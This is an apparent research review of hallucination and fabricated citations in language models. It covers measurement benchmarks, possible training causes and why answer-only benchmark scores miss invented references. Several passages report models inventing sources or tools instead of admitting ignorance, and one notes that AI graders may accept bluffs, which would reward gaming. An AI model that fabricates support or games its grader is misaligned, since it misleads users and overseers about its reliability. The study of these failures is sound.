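Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4%. Fable 5.2's rate works out to about 57%, so when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. The Gemini models get fewer questions right than Fable 5.2, at most about 66%, since neither has one of the three highest net scores. Someone whose questions are mostly answerable might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone working at the edge of what is known would probably be safer with Gemini 4. A low hallucination rate is not enough on its own. The lowest on the old version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that could reach that rate only by almost never guessing.

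### Checking each claim against its source

Short questions are easy to grade, but people often ask for explanations several paragraphs long. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation had three answers. Except in coding, the prompts required in-text citations for factual claims.

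For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions per subject and checked up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model in each subject. A language model extracted the claims and their citations. A second model searched the web, opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and picked out the relevant passages. A judge then decided whether each source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that failed either check. For coding, it is the share of answers that contained a nonexistent package, import or function call.

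The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was correct and 87.9% of decisions about its content. The two annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. This check covered only about 120 claims from ten answers.

The models include OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), each with and without reasoning before the answer. The table gives hallucination rates without web search.

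| Older → newer model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 52.8% → 46.4% | 91.1% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 72.7% | 50.3% → 36.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking → GPT-5.2-thinking | 46.9% → 33.5% | 87.3% → 75.3% | 83.8% → 74.0% | 41.2% → 32.2% |

The newer model did better in all eight comparisons. On research questions, it improved by about 12 percentage points in both pairs, and the choice of which claims to sample is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The number of incorrect references in the opening answers also fell, from 299 to 166 without reasoning and from 223 to 152 with it, though the prompt in this test required citations, unlike the prompt in the mathematics study.

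A true statement fails if it is attached to the wrong paper, so rates of 75% or more do not mean that three-quarters of the statements were false. Under the published instructions for judging legal claims, a claim also fails if the source supports only part of it or if any detail of the citation is wrong. Fan and colleagues say the instructions for research claims are similar. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of claims, but 73.8% failed the content check. Models seem better at citing real papers than at stating what those papers contain. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles appear in many places online, while detailed findings often appear only in the full text.

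On research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 75.3% to 52.6% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 84.0% to 29.6%. With search, about 7% of each model's claims had a faulty reference, but many still described the source wrongly. In law, search made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. A change of tools can therefore affect the rate more than a move to a newer model generation.

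### Obscure topics and invented ones

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions they wrote about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about things they had made up. One question asked who wrote a paper that doesn't exist, and another asked for the identifier of a real paper with six citations. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more wrong answers about the obscure ones. This may be because an obscure paper, unlike an invented one, leaves just enough of a trace in the model's parameters to prompt a guess.

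If a developer measures hallucination by asking about things that don't exist, a new model might abstain almost every time. That result would be little evidence of how the model handles real but seldom-discussed findings, which research questions usually involve.

GPT-5.2-thinking abstained from answering considerably more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure topics, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning. A newer model that reasons before answering may therefore abstain more or less than its predecessor, depending on how its developer trained it.

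### Asking for everything a model knows

Fixed questions test only what the question writer thought to ask. In Giordano and Razniewski's *Beyond Questions* (2026), models receive the name of a person, place or thing and must list every fact they know about it, or return an empty list if they don't know it. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a building, "located in" and a city. The names come from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, and the reference material for each name is its article and up to 20 other web documents.

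Giordano and Razniewski use three measures:

precision = supported facts in the model's list / all facts in the model's list

recall = reference facts that the list covers / all reference facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a model makes unsupported statements, and recall falls when it leaves things out. F1 is low if either one is low.

Across nine generations of OpenAI's models tested on the same 200 names, F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, but not steadily. GPT-5 scored only 0.165, GPT-5.1 reached 0.417 and GPT-5.2 fell back to 0.234.

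GPT-5.2's F1 score was much lower than GPT-5.1's because it listed few facts, with a recall of 13.5%. Of the facts it did list, 87.7% were supported, the highest precision of the nine models. Precision stayed between 75% and 88% across all nine, so the large swings in F1 came mostly from how much each model stated. GPT-5.5's recall must have been about 30%, given its F1 score and that range of precision.

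The judge's errors make it hard to measure any further gain in precision. When Giordano and Razniewski submitted facts taken directly from Wikipedia, the judge accepted only 91.5% of them, not far above GPT-5.2's 87.7%. "Unsupported" also includes statements that the retrieved passages neither confirm nor contradict. Across the 20 models in the main experiment, the judge classified 24.2% of statements this way and only 11.5% as contradicting the passages.

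The trade-off between stating more and being right also appears within a single model. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 listed about 11 facts per name with a precision of 85.3%, and it returned an empty list for 90 of 500 names. At high effort, it listed about 23 facts per name with a precision of 76.9%, and it returned an empty list for only 15 names. Supported facts rose from about 9 to 18 per name, while unsupported facts rose from roughly 1.6 to 5.3. Changing only this setting could produce the same pattern that Son and colleagues found between generations, with many more claims and more bad ones among them.

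Other models hardly changed with effort, so this pattern is not general. GPT-5.4's precision, for example, stayed between 83.5% and 85.1% at all three effort levels.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested models on 100 names of things that don't exist. GPT-5.4 returned facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. So even models that usually recognise an invented name can make up facts fairly often, particularly when the name is plausible.

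### How much of this concerns research-level questions

On questions with known answers, the general claim that newer models get more facts wrong doesn't hold for the newest models of the three large American developers. OpenAI's models gave fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in every subject in HalluHard. Google's models improved mostly by guessing less. Anthropic's record is less even. Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5, but Fable 5.2 then got many more answers right on a harder set of questions. The findings on early GPT models and o3 were real, but the trend did not continue.

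But hardly any of these tests use research-level questions. PersonQA covers facts about people, and *Beyond Questions* draws on Wikipedia. AA-Omniscience covers specialist subjects, but each question tests recall of a single published fact. A model could correctly give the heating value of coal coke and every similar figure and still be wrong about whether a lemma is true.

HalluHard's research questions come closest to the hard ones this report is about. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write them from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had between 5 and 30. One question asks how survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen, handles incomplete observations. The answer can be found in a good textbook. The questions based on little-cited papers are presumably harder,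 but their answers are also in the literature, and Fan and colleagues don't report the two halves separately in their main results.

The tests also provide little evidence about the companies whose models produced more fake references on open mathematics problems. HalluHard includes recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI but not their predecessors, and *Beyond Questions* compares successive generations of models only from OpenAI. The improvements at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may not extend to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

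The general claim remains largely untested for research-level questions. A direct test would be to give DeepSeek R1 and V4-Pro the same recently solved problems, closed-book, and have mathematicians mark every factual statement in their answers as right, wrong or impossible to judge. The test would also need to record abstentions and report both the number and the share of errors.

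## Why newer models might invent more references

On the open mathematics problems, the newer models mentioned more references in all four matched pairs, but the share that were fake rose in only two. The main thing to explain is therefore why newer models name so many more sources. Any explanation must also fit the finding that this increase almost disappears on school competition problems.

### A search habit without the search tool

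Son and colleagues suggest that the habit of inventing references comes from reinforcement learning with search tools. Developers now often train models to run searches and open pages, and reward them for basing their claims on what they find. The models learn to cite papers, books and web addresses routinely. Without internet access, they may keep citing sources but invent them because they can't look them up.

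If this conjecture is right, a model trained with search should cite more than an otherwise identical model, even when neither can search, and it should invent far fewer references once it can search. It could also explain the near-zero difference on competition problems, where looking things up seldom helps. Son and colleagues add that the rise appears in models from three developers, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's training data. But none of their experiments isolates the effect of search training from the other differences between model generations.

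Kimi K2, one of the older models, fits the conjecture poorly. Moonshot AI built it for work with tools and subtitled its technical report *Open Agentic Intelligence*, but K2 named only 1.9 sources per trace. Training with tools is apparently not enough to make a model cite heavily.

The closest experiment so far concerns invented tools rather than invented references. For *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues wrote questions that a model can answer only by calling a particular tool, such as a function that returns the current time, and then withheld that tool. In one set of 296 questions the model had no tools, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted how often the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead of admitting that it couldn't answer.

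Researchers trained two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use tools, with the same data and the same reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Version of the model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
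| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Tool training therefore made the model more likely to invent tools it lacked, much as the conjecture predicts for sources. Most of the increase appeared only when the model also learned to reason first, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning itself. But the reasoning version also learned the tool-use tasks much better, so a stronger habit of using tools could account for part of the gap.

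If the same holds for references, it might explain the difference between the two Kimi models. K2 had tool training but probably answered without long reasoning, while K2.6, which can reason at length, named 60 sources per trace.

Yin and colleagues also trained the model only on school mathematics problems, without tools, and it still invented more tools afterwards. That makes search training a weaker explanation, since any reasoning training might have a similar effect. But DeepSeek R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning and named only 4.9 sources per trace, so reasoning training doesn't reliably make models cite many sources.

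Inventing a tool is also quite different from inventing a reference. Many of the questions told the model to use a tool by name, whereas the mathematics prompt never mentioned sources. Newer models don't always show the effect, either. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a generation newer than Qwen2.5, invented a missing tool on only 4% to 9% of the questions, whether or not they reasoned first.

The only evidence on references themselves is informal. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a guide to using AI in research, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often gives a plausible but wrong citation when its web search is off and it has to recall where a theorem appears. This fits the conjecture, but it would be just as unsurprising in a model that had never used a search tool.

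### Rewards for guessing

Models may also invent things because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, and the test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this scoring, guessing is better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

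Kalai and colleagues propose to change this by stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the model with a 20% chance can expect to lose 0.6 points by guessing. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points and the expected loss is 7.0. Saying "I don't know" still scores zero, so it becomes the better choice.

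Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. If developers keep the training methods that score best on such tests, they will tend to keep methods that lead models to guess.

The argument explains invented answers better than invented references. This kind of grading neither rewards nor penalizes a fake paper cited in the working. The incentive to answer could still lead to invented references indirectly, because a model that continues to an answer has more steps to support than one that stops. Kalai and colleagues also point out that language models grade some of these benchmarks and may occasionally accept a bluff. If these graders are more likely to accept an argument that names an author and a theorem, training would reinforce the naming. Nobody has shown that this happened with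 the eight models on the mathematics problems.

Older models were graded similarly, so the incentive explains a rise only if the newer ones had more training of this kind. That is plausible, but no one can check it unless the developers publish much more about their training.

There is better evidence that a different reward can reduce errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that reasoning models make substantially more false statements in long answers, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for factual accuracy. Across six benchmarks, the rate of false statements fell by 23.1 percentage points, and the answers became over 20% more detailed. When Yin and colleagues trained their tool-using model to prefer honest refusals, its rate of inventing missing tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

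### Longer traces

If longer traces were the whole explanation, newer and older models would name about the same number of sources per thousand words.

The lengths of the eight models' traces are unknown, but two other measurements by Son and colleagues allow a rough check. If V4-Pro's traces were as long as in the separate length test, about 21,400 tokens, its 57.8 sources work out to 2.7 per thousand tokens. R1, with 4.9 sources, would have the same rate only if its traces averaged about 1,800 tokens, which would be very short for a model trained to reason at length.

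We can do a similar calculation for the smaller Qwen pair. The training traces that Qwen3-30B and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for ResearchMath-14K averaged about 11,000 tokens, though with a different prompt and after the longest traces had been removed. If Qwen3-30B wrote that much in the comparison, Qwen3.5-35B would have needed about 62,000 tokens per trace to name 5.6 times as many sources at the same rate per token. That is nearly three times V4-Pro's average. Longer traces probably account for some of the rise, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

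### Writing like a mathematician

Mathematicians cite results instead of proving everything from scratch, and a model trained on their papers may do the same when a problem reads like part of a paper. This is consistent with models citing heavily on research-level problems and only lightly on competition problems.

The search for stock phrases provides some further support. Phrases that stand in for a proof, such as "clearly" and "well-known", appeared in 92% to 95% of traces on every problem set, including the competition problems, where citation-like words were rare. So the models take shortcuts on all the problem sets, but present them as citations mainly when the subject is academic. However, the phrase list includes very common wording such as "must be", so the search would probably miss a real difference between the sets.

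Older models also learned from mathematical papers, so imitation alone doesn't explain why newer ones cite more. Newer models might have trained on more of these papers, or on other models' traces, which can pass on habits. Yin and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs invented missing tools on 74.3% of questions, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version. Son and colleagues trained a small model on unfiltered traces, and it produced degenerate text and hallucinations. They suspect that the fabricated citations and abandoned attempts in those traces contributed.

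### Recognising a paper without being able to name it

Language models can recognise facts they cannot recall, much as a person may recognise a book's title on a shelf without being able to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced how this gap develops. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They then trained eight small open-weight models on the sentences. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and whether it could judge a suggested answer ("Is this the cure?").

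Every model that Davidson and colleagues trained learned to judge answers before it could produce them. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same order on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers used share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither state nor recognise facts with the least coverage. They could only recognise facts with more coverage, and could do both when there was more still. They did not fully reach that last stage for lottery numbers in any year.

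References to obscure papers may often fall into the middle stage. A model might have seen enough text in training to recognise a paper on a particular cubic surface but not enough to reproduce its title, so it writes something close. Long post-training could make this worse by reducing what the model can produce. But that would raise the share of references that are fake rather than the number of references, and that share fell in the larger Qwen pair. The gap between recognising and reproducing a reference helps explain why models invent references at all, but does little to explain why newer models name more sources. Davidson and colleagues didn't test references, and their extra training was much narrower than a developer's post-training.

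The gap suggests that having the model judge each reference after writing it could help, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives reasons to expect only partial success. The paper reviews studies of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

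In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. If references behave like short factual answers, a model such as V4-Pro, which fabricates a fifth of its references, would have to withhold many real references to remove most of the fake ones.

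### A prompt that removed most of the fakes

Son and colleagues reduced a model's fabricated citations by changing only the prompt. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking the same 500 problems from ResearchMath-14K twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to commit to a complete attempt. Claude Opus 5 then labelled the responses. With the new prompt, the share of responses containing fabricated citations fell from 38% to 7%. The share in which the model refused, called the problem open or surveyed known results instead of trying to solve it fell from 22% to 0%.

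The model's parameters were identical both times, so its stored knowledge of papers was the same. Gaps in that knowledge can explain why a particular reference is fake, but the model evidently didn't have to give one. This favours habit as an explanation, where habit broadly means how a model handles a step it can't justify. It doesn't favour search training in particular, because Qwen3-30B is one of the older models that cite relatively little.

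The prompt's wording makes the result harder to interpret. It doesn't mention fake references, but it includes the instruction "Do NOT survey the literature in place of solving". It also requires the model to label any unproven step as an unproven assumption and not present it as a "standard result". The model therefore had less reason to cite papers, and it was allowed to state an assumption where it might otherwise have cited one.

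Removing the surveys would explain at most 22 of the 31 percentage points of improvement, even if every non-attempt had contained a fake reference. Genuine attempts must therefore have improved too.

The model may have cited less without getting better at telling real papers from invented ones. If fakes were spread randomly across responses, a drop from 38% to 7% in the share of responses containing any would correspond to a drop from 0.48 to 0.07 fakes per response on average. Citing about 85% fewer references, with the same proportion of fakes, would be enough to produce that drop. This estimate is rough because fakes cluster in practice, and Son and colleagues don't report the total number of references, which would show whether the model cited less.

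The result also complicates the argument about guessing. The prompt instructs the model to guess if it doesn't know, and to prefer a confident, wrong attempt to a cautious one. If willingness to guess produced fake references, this prompt should have made them more common, but it didn't. The model apparently filled the gaps in its knowledge some other way, and a response with fewer fake references can still contain just as much wrong mathematics.

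Instructions don't always work this well. When Yin and colleagues told their tool-trained model not to use any tool it hadn't been given, its rate of inventing missing tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Their instruction ruled out those tools without offering another way to finish the task. Testing each part of the committed-attempt prompt separately, on both newer and older models, could show whether the labelled assumptions account for most of its effect.

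### Whether search removes the problem

Rao and colleagues found that models still invent references when they can search, so being unable to look references up can't be the only cause. All ten commercial systems in their main test could search, yet between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no archived copy. Some of those pages may have existed without anyone archiving them, but that is unlikely to explain most of the dead addresses.

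None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy. A system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally pick up a page that used to exist, as the Claude models did. The lack of archived copies suggests that the four OpenAI models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them.

More searching didn't guarantee fewer fabrications either. The two deep research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight lighter systems. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent fabricated a much smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest it may have cited only pages it had visited, though they couldn't check this.

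Checking each link afterwards worked much better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed the test fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, most of which probably worked. For a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead, because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

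People who build AI systems for research have reached similar conclusions. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that systems that didn't take their references from retrieved papers hallucinated up to 21% of them. *QED* (2026), on a proof-writing system, reports without giving a figure that a high percentage of citations from Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty when no separate checker examined them. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted mathematics, tells the model never to write a citation from memory alone and to confirm every entry by web search.

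A real source may still be useless for the argument. *Re²Math* (2026) tested whether models could find a published theorem to justify a given step in a research-level proof. Several models often found real sources, but the best one found a theorem that was valid for the proof only 7.0% of the time. In HalluHard, too, models with search gave faulty references much less often than they made claims the source didn't support. Models that search and check their references could bring the share of fake ones close to zero, but mathematicians would still have to do most of their own checking.

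These results are evidence against the simplest version of the search-habit conjecture, in which the missing search tool is the only problem. They don't refute it, because nobody has tested the eight models on the same mathematics problems with search switched on.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The decisive test would be to train two copies of one base model by reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same reward, allowing only one to search during training. Both would reason before answering. The experimenter would compare them at points in training where they solved equally many problems, so that neither had simply learned more, and would also compare both with the base model.

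All three would then attempt the same research-level problems with and without search, using a prompt that doesn't mention references. The same checker would count how many references each version mentions and how many of them are fake. The experimenter could control for length by giving all the models the same token limit. A limit may change how a model works, so it would also help to count references in the first 10,000 tokens of unrestricted traces.

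| Explanation | Expected result with search off | Expected effect of switching search on |
|---|---|---|
| Search habit | The search-trained copy names far more sources than the other copy, many of them fake | Its fakes fall sharply |
| Rewards for guessing | Both copies invent more than the base model, by similar amounts | Fakes remain where search finds nothing |
| Longer traces | The differences disappear at equal length | No consistent change at equal length |
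| Imitation of papers | Both copies cite about equally, and less when problems are worded as exam questions | Real sources replace some fakes |
| Weaker recall after training | The fake share rises in both copies, but mentions don't | Fakes fall in both copies |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If the search-trained copy named many more sources with search off, but the gap in fake references remained with search on, training would have taught it to cite more than it checks. Yin and colleagues ran their comparison on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a university group could probably afford a first version of this experiment. But a model that small will have learned about few specialised papers, so researchers would need to find the same pattern in a larger one before applying the result to V4-Pro or K2.6.

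## What rising benchmark scores do and do not measure

Whichever of these explanations is right, a benchmark that grades only final answers could not have revealed the rise in fake references. This is one instance of a broader argument about benchmark scores:

1. Most hard benchmarks grade a final answer.
2. A fabricated reference in the working or the supporting text leaves that grade unchanged.
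3. Some newer models score higher than older ones and also fabricate more references per response.
4. A score therefore does not show whether readers can trust the statements a model makes in support of its answer.

We can't safely assume that a model with a better benchmark score fabricates less. The way benchmarks grade is enough to support this conclusion, and evidence on newer models also shows that scores and fabrications have risen together.

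### How hard benchmarks grade

A computer can easily and consistently check a number against an answer key. Grading a page of argument takes an expert or another AI model, so the designers of hard tests usually write questions with short answers. For most mathematics tests, the prompt in *DeepSeek-V4* instructs the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. For V4-Pro at its highest setting, the prompt also requires a rigorous proof, even on tests with short answers, such as IMOAnswerBench.

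Research-level tests often work the same way. CritPt, a physics benchmark, has 71 challenges, and experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one. According to Epoch AI, an automated system scores the answers, which are arrays of numbers, symbolic expressions or Python functions. CritPt also divides its challenges into about 190 smaller tasks to test intermediate steps, but it still grades the model's answer at each step rather than its justification.

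Models with the same benchmark score can perform very differently. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that most benchmarks for AI agents reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. When Hu reran one of them, Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that the tests discard. Hu studied task performance, not references, but a pass or fail also discards information about references.

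So far, only a minority of benchmarks grade the text supporting an answer. First Proof's reviewers grade attribution, HalluHard checks whether sources support claims, and QEDBench grades university-level proofs.

### Whether a fake reference can change the grade

Answer-only grading does not check the references in a model's working, so a fake reference lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong answer. If a model relies on a false theorem that it attributes to an invented paper, its answer may be wrong. But the answer can be right if the theorem happens to be true, and the model then loses no marks for inventing the source.

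Training on fabrications could also lower scores. Son and colleagues trained a small model on unfiltered traces, and it scored close to zero on nearly every benchmark. In contrast, three Qwen3 base models trained on 5,000 traces from the committed-attempt prompt gained an average of 9.2 points. The two sets of traces differed in several ways, so this is weak evidence that the fake citations caused the low scores. It gives developers a reason to remove fabrications from training data, but even after doing so, they can't tell from the score how many fake references the finished model produces.

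### Scores of the tested models

*DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for two of the newer models from the mathematics study, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The models had no tools except in the last row, where they could search the web and run Python code.

| Test | V4-Pro without thinking | V4-Pro at its highest setting | K2.6 with thinking |
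|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (expert questions) | 7.7 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 (student mathematics competition) | 31.7 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 0.4 | 38.3 | 24.0 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 57.9 | 36.9 |
| HLE with tools | not given | 48.2 | 54.0 |

The comparison leaves out the older models, R1 and K2, so it doesn't show how much either pair improved. But DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro at its highest setting outperforms all earlier open models, which include R1, on reasoning benchmarks. It also calls K2.6 the previous best open model, which puts K2.6 ahead of K2. So by DeepSeek's account the newer model in each pair is better, and Son and colleagues found that it produced more fakes per trace. DeepSeek's comparison includes no Qwen models, so the two Qwen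 pairs can't yet support the claim that scores and fakes rose together.

Longer reasoning could account for part of both increases. With the same parameters, V4-Pro's score on HLE rises from 7.7% to 37.7% at maximum reasoning length. K2 probably answered without long reasoning. If so, this difference may have both raised K2.6's score and allowed it to include more references.

The benchmark scores of the two newer models were also a poor guide to which one invented more references. V4-Pro beats K2.6 on four of the five tests without tools, including by 21 points on short factual questions. Yet on the open mathematics problems, V4-Pro produced more fake references per trace (11.6 compared with 8.3), and a larger share of its references were fake (20.1% compared with 13.8%). Son and colleagues may have used different settings from DeepSeek, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

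### When a correct answer is enough

Benchmark scores measure how often a model reaches a known answer, and that ability has improved enormously. For many purposes, a correct answer matters more than the citations supporting it. An engineer who can test a predicted load against a measurement loses little if the calculation cites a paper that doesn't exist. But a researcher working on an open problem has no known answer to check against and has to judge a proposed solution by its supporting statements, which answer-only grading doesn't check.

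Many users also have search, which the models in the mathematics study lacked. DeepSeek's website and app use search whether or not the model is in thinking mode. However, V4 is instructed to decide whether a request needs a web search, and it might well answer a request for a proof without one. The HalluHard results also showed that search does more to ensure that a source exists than that it supports the claim. A score from a test with search is the right one for these users, but if the test grades only answers, the score does not cover the sources.

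Computer-checked proofs are a stronger objection, at least in mathematics. V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates with a system that first writes solutions in ordinary language and discards those that fail its own checks. An agent then uses the remaining solutions to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a draft relies on an invented theorem, the agent has to prove that theorem or find another proof. A fake reference therefore can't make an invalid proof pass, and readers don't need to trust the model's citations.

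That protection covers only work written in a form that a computer can check. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean and check that the translation means the same thing, which is harder for an open problem that involves new definitions than for a competition question. The introduction to a checked proof may still credit the wrong people or misdescribe earlier results. Medicine, law and history, where much of the evidence comes from sources, have no equivalent of Lean.

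Queen and Zou found that many findings about language models had gone out of date, and the finding about fake references may soon be out of date too. DeepSeek has already released a newer model, V4.1-Flash, which has a rating of 3471 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, compared with 3348 for V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)). It may invent more or fewer references than V4-Pro, but the Codeforces rating doesn't show which, because it depends on whether programs work. The argument about grading will still hold for newer models as long as benchmarks grade only answers.

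### Better scores from mostly incorrect traces

Son and colleagues' main experiment shows how poorly a score can reflect the soundness of the reasoning behind it. They trained three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, separately on three collections of reasoning traces of about 0.9 billion tokens each. One collection consisted of attempts at ResearchMath-14K problems, while the other two, DASD and Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, draw mainly on competition-style problems or problems with checkable answers.

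Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI judges that found so few correct ResearchMath traces, also rated 1,000 traces from each of the other two collections. They judged whether the final approach in each trace was sound, without penalizing false starts. The table compares their ratings with the average change in the three models' scores after training, in percentage points.

| Training traces | Rated correct by Fable 5.1 | Rated correct by GPT-5.6 Sol | Change on graduate- and research-level tests | Change on olympiad-level tests |
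|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 | 92.3% | 77.8% | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| DASD | 82.6% | 72.5% | 0.0 | +9.5 |
| ResearchMath | 4.3% | 3.7% | +2.1 | +6.9 |

The collection with by far the fewest correct traces produced the only average gain on graduate- and research-level tests, so a higher benchmark score is poor evidence that the model learned from sound reasoning. The judges had no reference solutions and may have made mistakes, but of the 994 traces they both assessed, they agreed that 628 were incorrect and only 25 were correct. Even if they missed several times as many correct traces as they found, most of the traces were unsound.

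The gain is small. Across the three models, it is about seven more correct answers on 315 HLE questions and about four more on 143 questions from ArxivMath, a test based on recent papers. After training, the best of the three models averaged only 10.6% on the graduate- and research-level tests. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and test, but in four the rise was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the trained model. Son and colleagues trained each model only once on each collection, so another training run might have given a somewhat different result.

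Mostly incorrect traces could help because a failed proof can contain many correct steps, along with definitions and techniques that seldom appear in competition problems. Son and colleagues suggest that this subject matter is part of the explanation, and that the variety of reasoning may also help. They converted traces into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated how many distinct items each collection contained. ResearchMath scored 139, DASD 117 and Nemotron 101. These scores measure how much the texts differ, not how many mathematical ideas they contain, and the collections also came from different models. Correctness might still help if everything else were equal, but this experiment can't test that.

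The result also does not show that the trained models reason badly, since a model can learn from a failed proof without repeating its mistake. On HLE and Soohak, Son and colleagues used only questions with whole-number answers and did not grade the models' working. On QEDBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the proofs, models trained on a mixture of DASD and ResearchMath scored an average of 5.7 points higher than models trained on the same amount of DASD alone. This is some evidence that the written arguments improved as well as the answers, though it relies on a single AI judge.

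The experiment also provides little evidence about fake references, because Son and colleagues used a prompt that made fabricated citations rare and screened the traces for citation-like phrases. It concerns incorrect mathematics, which extends the argument beyond citations. A score can rise after training on unsound reasoning, just as it can rise while a model invents more sources, and the only way to check the reasoning is to read it.

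### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks diverging?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think tests of checkable tasks give a misleading picture of how close it is to automating research.

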